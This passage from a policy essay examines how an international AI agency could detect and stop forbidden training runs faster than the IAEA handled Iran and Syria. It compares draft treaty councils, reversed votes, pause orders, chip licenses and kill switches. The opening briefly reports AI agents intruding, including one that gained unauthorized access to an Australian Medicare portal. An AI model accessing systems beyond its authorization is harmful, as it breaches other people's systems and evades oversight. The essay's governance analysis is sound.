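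The second case took longer to come to light. In June 2026 an AI agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government learned of it on September 10, at least 72 days later. Part of that time may have passed before anyone noticed the access.

Both were company incidents, and neither broke a treaty. OpenAI's week would fit within the agency's 16 days, but the company had advantages that the agency would lack. Hugging Face had noticed the attack and made it public, whereas a forbidden training run may have no victim to report it. OpenAI could also search its own systems without asking permission. The outside investigators studied how the agents had behaved and reasoned, which requires records that only the developer has. Their reports would still have come too late for a run that would pass the limit in 26 days.

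The Australian case is the better warning for an agency, because a government learned about an intrusion into its own system more than two months after it happened. An agreement could require companies to report such incidents to the agency within days of discovering them. But a state that was training a forbidden model would ignore that duty along with the others, so an agency should expect to need longer than the week that OpenAI needed, which is closer to the best case.

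## How an AI agency's governing body could decide sooner

Iran's two cases stalled after the Secretariat had reported the facts, so better evidence would have done little to speed them up. The Board took 684 days to make its first finding and 454 days to report its second one to the Security Council. An AI agency could have complete records of a forbidden training run and still lose months if its governing body has no deadline for acting.

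### Who would decide under two draft treaties

Two proposals include draft treaty clauses. In one, by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an Executive Council with two founding members, the United States and China, would judge whether states comply. A technical body would do the work that the Secretariat does at the IAEA. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the text as an example of an agreement to prohibit superintelligence, AI that is much better than people at all mental tasks.

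The other is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book about the same danger. It shares much of its wording with the MIRI draft but would create an agency open to all states, with a council of 15. Its drafters admit they are not policymakers and don't know international law well.

| | Two-member council | 15-member council |
|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and China, perhaps others later | The five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected states |
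| Vote needed for a finding | Consensus | Majority, with no veto |
| Accused state's reply | Acknowledgment in 36 hours, explanation in 5 days | The same |
| Council's deadline to approve an inspection | None | None |
| Access after approval | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Council's deadline for a finding | None | None |
| Power to pause a run | Technical body, but either country can veto the order | The agency |

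The two-member council could rarely find against one of its own members. "All proactive Executive Council decisions require consensus among members", so a finding that China had broken the agreement would need China's vote. The IAEA's Board voted on five of its seven findings, and at least one governor opposed each of those five. In 1991 the only vote against the finding on Iraq was Iraq's own. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without both countries, and they expect each country's intelligence services to check on the other. The two countries could raise complaints against each other in the council, but it could rarely rule on them.

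The 15-member council could outvote any member, but its drafters don't say whether a finding needs a majority of all 15 members or only of those voting. The IAEA's finding on Syria, which 17 of 35 governors supported, would have failed if it had needed a majority of the whole board.

Both drafts set a deadline for the accused state but no clear deadline for the council. The state has five days to explain itself, half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But the clause on penalties begins "If the Executive Council determines there was a violation", and it gives no date or standard of proof for that decision. The nearest thing to a deadline is a rule in the If Anyone Builds It draft that "a vote will be taken" if the council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. That rule is meant for changes to technical limits, and it is unclear whether it covers breaches.

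A slow council would be dangerous for the accused state too. Both drafts let a state with credible evidence of a forbidden AI project take "Protective Actions" against it, including cyberattacks and air strikes, and the council reviews the action only afterwards. The short deadlines in the drafts are meant to persuade states to wait for a ruling first. In 2007 Israel bombed Syria's reactor rather than rely on the IAEA, and a council with no deadline would give governments the same reason to act alone.

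The If Anyone Builds It draft says that unauthorized AI development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". This would save a lot of time, because governors would only have to decide whether someone had trained a model above the limit without permission. They would not have to argue about the state's motives, as IAEA governors did for years over Iran.

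### A deadline for the vote

The simplest remedy is a deadline for the governing body to vote. If the IAEA Board had been required to vote within 30 days of each report of a breach, it would have voted on Iran by December 10, 2003, 654 days earlier than it did. A deadline makes governors take a position, but it doesn't guarantee a majority for a finding of noncompliance. The Board might well have voted no, because the Europeans had just made their agreement with Tehran and a finding would probably have failed without them. Iran could then have called the result an acquittal.

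A deadline for governors would also not have helped in Syria's case, where the Board voted 16 days after the concluding report and the delay came earlier. It could even push more of the delay into that earlier stage, because it would start only when the Director General sent the report. Findlay describes how Mohamed ElBaradei took the final drafting of reports into his own office. Tariq Rauf, who worked under him, says that ElBaradei never changed a report substantially but sometimes suggested waiting until a situation was clearer. A deadline would give a Director General who expected the vote to fail another reason to wait.

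The staff therefore need a deadline as well. The Board set one in November 2024, when it asked for an assessment of Iran by the spring, and it voted 12 days after receiving the assessment. An AI agency could require the staff to report what they know within a fixed number of days after the first specific alert, even if they know only that the state has not answered. A "no" vote should leave the case open, so that governors could vote again as soon as new evidence arrived.

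### Findings that stand unless a majority objects

A governing body can also treat a breach as established unless members vote to reject the finding. Both AI treaty drafts model their inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but leave out its similar rule for inspections. Under the convention, a member can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member, and the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote. The MIRI draft requires consensus to approve such an inspection, and the other draft requires a majority. An undecided council would therefore block an inspection under either AI draft but not under the convention. The convention's rule is untested because no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

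If the reversed rule had applied to findings, the Europeans would have been in a much harder position in 2003. The Non-Aligned Movement, Russia and China together fell short of a majority on the Board that voted in 2005. If rejecting a finding had required a majority of all members, those governments would have needed others' support to clear Iran of breaches it had admitted, and waiting would have let the finding stand. If rejection had required only a majority of those voting, they could have won once enough European governments abstained, so how votes are counted matters as much as the reversal.

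This would have removed most of the 684 days, unless some European governments had been willing to vote for Iran. It would not have shortened the long investigation in Syria. Its main weakness is that the staff's report would become almost a verdict, and governments would pressure the staff instead of each other. Findlay thinks the IAEA is right to make the Board responsible for declaring noncompliance, because this helps the Secretariat keep its reputation for neutrality. An AI agency could limit this problem by using the reversed rule only for breaches that involve little judgment, such as a large undeclared run or a missed deadline for access.

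### How the Iran deal's sanctions clause worked

The best-known reversed vote is in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. When the Security Council endorsed the deal, it ended its earlier sanctions on a condition known as "snapback". A participant that believed Iran was seriously breaking the deal could notify the Council, after a dispute procedure that could take 35 days. The sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted.

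A permanent member can normally veto sanctions. Under this clause, a veto could only stop the Council from continuing sanctions relief, and stopping the relief would bring the sanctions back. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could therefore restore the sanctions alone, and Russia and China could not prevent it.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom notified the Council on August 28, 2025. On September 9, Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections. On September 19, the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Four members supported it, nine opposed it and two abstained, so no veto was needed to defeat it. On September 26, Russia and China proposed another six months for diplomacy, which failed by the same vote. The old resolutions came back into force on September 28, Greenwich time, 31 days after the notification.

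The clause ran on schedule once it was invoked, but the governments took years to invoke it. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019, and the three governments opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. They notified the Council more than five and a half years later, when their right to do so was about to expire. The United States had tried to invoke the clause in August 2020, but most of the Council's members held that it had lost the right by leaving the deal. The clause also could not make states carry out the result, and Russia and China refuse to recognize it.

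An AI agreement could copy the reversed vote, but it would need a deadline shorter than 30 days, since a training run could pass its limit before then. It should also let the staff start the countdown, because governments with a negotiation to protect will often decide that it is too early.

### Experts for the facts, governments for the consequences

When the Board finds a state in noncompliance, it both confirms what the state did and takes a political step against it. That gave governors who accepted the facts about Iran a reason to hold back. At an AI agency, a panel of experts could make binding findings of fact, leaving governments to decide only how to respond.

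For Iran this would have removed nearly all of the 684 days, because ElBaradei's report of November 2003 had already concluded that Iran had breached its obligation to comply. The delays in reporting Iran to the Security Council would have remained, since the governors were then arguing about consequences. In Syria the panel would have had as little access as the inspectors did. It might still have concluded earlier that the building was a reactor, since most of the evidence was available by the end of 2008.

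Experts also disagree. Findlay reports that Yousry Abushady, a section head in the Department of Safeguards, argued from his experience with reactor design that the building in Syria could not have been a reactor. The department heard him out and overruled him, and he says he resigned in protest. The discoveries of 2026 proved the department right. A panel would need a similar procedure, with a vote and a published dissent, so that one objecting member could not delay the result.

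Governments would also fight over who sits on the panel. Both AI drafts let the inspected state approve the members of an inspection team, which could delay an inspection by days, although they reduce this risk by having the agency keep lists of inspectors approved in advance. The agency should likewise choose its panel before any state is accused. The technical body in the MIRI draft would be a weak substitute for such a panel, because the United States or China could veto its decisions.

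### Meetings at short notice

A 90-day run can fit between two regular meetings of the IAEA's Board, so an AI agency's council would have to meet within a day or two of a request. The Security Council can meet that quickly because each member keeps a representative at UN headquarters at all times. Neither AI draft sets a schedule for its council.

Emergency meetings alone would have saved little time on Iran. The Board could already call them, but it didn't in February 2004, when ElBaradei reported a serious new omission by Iran. They would most clearly have saved time in 2026, when 63 days passed between the collapse of American talks with Iran and the Board's vote to report Iran.

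States can also stop a meeting by staying away. The 15-member council would need ten members present, so six absent states could prevent any decision. Under a reversed vote, this tactic would fail, because the staff's finding would stand if the council could not meet.

### Halting a run before any finding

These remedies all shorten the time to a finding. An interim measure would instead make a slow finding less harmful, because the run would stop while governments argued. Iran's suspension of enrichment from 2003 worked roughly like this, but it was voluntary. An AI agreement could make the halt compulsory from the start.

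Courts often order temporary measures before they decide a case. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, can do this, and it has treated these orders as binding since 2001. Ukraine asked for one two days after Russia invaded in February 2022. Eighteen days later, the court voted 13 to 2 to order Russia to suspend its military operations. The court had to find Ukraine's claim plausible, but it did not have to decide first whether Ukraine was right. Russia ignored the order. The case shows that a standing body can act quickly, but that this achieves little without some means of enforcement.

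Both AI drafts let the agency "issue an order to pause a training run" if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behavior in a model. This power appears among the rules for runs that developers have declared, so it may not cover secret ones. For an undeclared run above the limit, both drafts rely on the state that discovers it to halt and report it. A government that had ordered the run would be very unlikely to do that. An agreement should explicitly let the agency halt any large undeclared run on reasonable suspicion, before it knows what the run is for.

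The order to pause a run should also expire after 30 days unless the council approves it. Both drafts apply this rule to the Director-General's emergency changes to technical limits, which take effect at once. A month is long enough for an investigation, and officials could not impose a permanent ban on their own.

A mistaken pause would do much less harm than a mistaken finding. Developers could resume training from their last saved copy of the model and would lose only the use of their chips for some days. That loss could still be large for a company racing its competitors, and a rival government might make accusations to cause it. The agency would need to publish its grounds for a pause, or at least share them with the council, and compensate developers it had stopped by mistake.

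Requiring permission before a training run would work even better, because any delay would then hold up the developer. In the MIRI draft, inspectors from the United States and China must both approve any declared run above 10²² FLOP in writing before it starts. The If Anyone Builds It draft lets a developer go ahead if the agency has not replied within 30 days, although the agency can extend that time as often as it likes. The 30-day limit protects companies from an agency that is slow to act, but an overloaded agency could accidentally allow a dangerous run by missing the deadline.

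Neither rule stops someone who never asks. Al Ramiah and colleagues would therefore build the limits into the hardware, so that large clusters are shut down, remotely or automatically, when they pass a threshold. They compare this to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying wages. They also describe a license that chips need to run. If licenses lasted seven days, the agency could stop a run by not renewing them, and a government that ignored the order would lose the use of its chips within a week. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, especially those that require hardware changes, are not ready.

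### Reporting a finding without another vote

After finding Iran in noncompliance, the Board twice waited to report it to the Security Council, once for 133 days and once for 454. Automatic reporting would have removed both waits, because the Director General would have sent the Council each finding on the day the Board made it, as he did on the Board's instructions after the findings on Libya and Syria.

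But governors would know when they voted that a finding would automatically lead to a report. In September 2005 the sponsors of the resolution on Iran gave up an immediate report to win votes for the finding. If the report had been automatic, they might have lost some of those votes, and the finding might have failed. Automatic reporting could therefore shorten the time between a finding and a report but lengthen the time before the finding. The danger would be smaller if the report only passed on information and left the Council free to do nothing, as in Libya's case, though an accused state might not trust the Council to take no action.

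An automatic report also doesn't ensure that action follows. The Security Council took no action on Syria after 2011, and the Board's report on Iran in 2026 led to a briefing.

Pierre Goldschmidt proposed that the Security Council settle its response before the next case arose, by adopting a binding resolution that would apply whenever the IAEA found any state in noncompliance. Inspectors would get wider powers in that state until the Agency could clear it. A companion resolution would keep safeguards on the nuclear material and equipment of any state that left the Non-Proliferation Treaty after such a finding. The Council has adopted neither resolution.

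His idea would have removed the bargaining at the Security Council, where each response is negotiated anew and any permanent member can block it. The accused state would also have known in advance which consequences it could avoid by cooperating. The idea would not have hurried the Board, and it might have made governors more cautious, because a finding would have had definite consequences. An AI agreement could write the consequences into the treaty. A finding could, for example, stop all deliveries of advanced chips to the state until inspectors confirmed that the run had ended. Governments would then argue about the penalty only once, while drafting the treaty, before they knew who would break it.

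### A timetable for a 90-day run

On paper, these remedies can fit within the time available. Suppose again that a developer secretly starts a training run like Grok 3's, which would pass a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP on about day 26, and that the agency gets an alert on day 10 naming the site. The timetable below takes the 24-hour access rule, the five days for an explanation and the 30-day expiry from the AI drafts. The other times are assumptions.

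| Day of the run | What happens | Share of the limit used |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The staff notify the state and the council, ask for an explanation and call for an inspection | 39% |
| 11 | The council's 24 hours to block the inspection run out | 43% |
| 12 | Inspectors must be inside the site | 47% |
| 15 | The state's explanation is due, and inspectors have had three days with the records | 58% |
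| 16 | The Director General orders a pause | 62% |
| 17 | The chips must be idle, and inspectors check the power meters | 66% |
| 19 | The council meets and can lift the pause by a majority | 66% |
| 30 | The panel of experts reports on the facts | 66% |
| 37 | The finding stands unless a majority of all members has rejected it, and goes to the Security Council the same day | 66% |
| 46 | The pause expires unless the council has extended it | 66% |

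The run stops seven days after the alert and nine days before it would have passed the limit. The finding comes 27 days after the alert, whereas the IAEA's first finding on Iran took 1,137 days.

Much of the speed comes from running the inspection and the state's explanation at the same time. Both AI drafts, however, have the accused state explain itself first, and the council helps only if that does not settle the matter. If the inspection had to wait for the explanation, the chips would go idle on day 22, with 86 percent of the limit used, even if the council still approved the visit in a day. Refusing inspectors would not help the state, because the Director General could then order the pause on day 12 instead of day 16.

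The schedule has little room for a late alert. If the first sign reached the agency on day 19, the run would pass the limit before the chips stopped. The schedule also works only if the limit is high enough. At Grok 3's pace, a developer would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the two drafts in about six hours, too fast for any council to vote, and by day 17 it would have used 66 times that amount. With a limit so low, the agency would have to rely on permission before the run and on chips that won't run without it, and the pause would only keep a large breach from growing.

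The weakest step in the table is the order on day 17, because a government that has hidden a run may ignore it, as Russia ignored the court's order. If the agency had power meters at the site, it would know within hours that the run was continuing, and other states would have nine days to react before the run passed the limit. That is better than learning of the run after it has ended, but what they could do in nine days depends on which state is responsible.

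### The case for leaving room

Findlay argues that the noncompliance process "cannot be rendered machine-like and automatic". No case has followed the direct path set out in the Statute. New problems appeared in Iran as old ones neared a solution, and A.Q. Khan's supply network linked the cases of Iran, Libya and North Korea. Findlay thinks that careful definitions will always fail in marginal cases, where the evidence is suspicious but not damning, and that the Agency needs freedom to find solutions its founders did not foresee.

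The suspension of enrichment at Natanz supports him, because diplomats won it and no automatic rule would have. But they won it under pressure from a deadline. Iran made the Tehran Declaration ten days before the Board's time limit expired in October 2003. It also signed the Cairo agreement during the 30-day countdown to sanctions. The Board went wrong in 2003 by treating the Tehran agreement as a substitute for its own judgment. In the timetable above, only the pause, the dates and the passing on of the finding are automatic. Governments could still negotiate about everything else while the run was halted.

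Findlay's point about marginal cases also applies to AI, even though a limit in FLOP looks precise. A developer might claim that two stages of training were separate runs, each below the limit. Both drafts try to prevent some of this with a lower limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models, but engineers will find cases that the drafters missed. An agency could pause a doubtful run and ask the experts, which is quicker than trying to write a definition that covers everything.

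Findlay explains that governments also keep these procedures vague because they know that the rules may one day apply to them, and because they fear malicious accusations. He mentions that in 1997 Cuba accused the United States of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and the other members concluded that the accusation was baseless. These reasons are strong but not decisive, because nearly every state has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and so accepted inspections that only a three-quarters vote can stop. Both AI drafts also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. Governments may have found such a rule easier to accept for chemical weapons, though, because few of them still wanted those weapons.

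A quick finding may also be wrong, as the inspectors' first impression of Iraq was in 1991. That is a good reason to give the experts until day 30, and to require proof for a finding but only suspicion for a pause. Some uncertainty would remain. After the vote on Syria, Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the Department of Safeguards, said that the case would have had much more substance if the Agency had first requested a special inspection and Syria had refused. An AI agency that always requested access, and recorded the refusal, would have that stronger case within two days.

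The risk that a state will cut off inspectors' access is harder to address. Iran ended its wider cooperation when the Board reported it to the UN Security Council in 2006, and North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after the Board demanded access. A state that expelled an AI agency's inspectors could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, compared with 90 days under the NPT, and the departing state would have to give up its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. A determined government could break these commitments too. But deferring to such a government would not be safer, since it could continue the run while the inspectors were still in the country.

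The proposals in this section would not work well against the most powerful states. The United States and China are the most able to carry out a forbidden training run, and under the MIRI draft either could block a finding against itself. The reversed veto in the Iran deal worked because the permanent members had agreed in advance to apply it to another country. Barring an accused member from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, would prevent this, but neither country may be willing to join on those terms. A ban on chip deliveries would also do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips.

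The drafters' fallback is force, which is hardly a remedy between two nuclear powers. If Anyone Builds It mentions another option as a safeguard against withdrawal. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's data centers that would let either side permanently shut down the other's. Neither would need a vote to stop a forbidden run, but each would have to trust the other not to use the switch in a trade dispute or at the start of a war.
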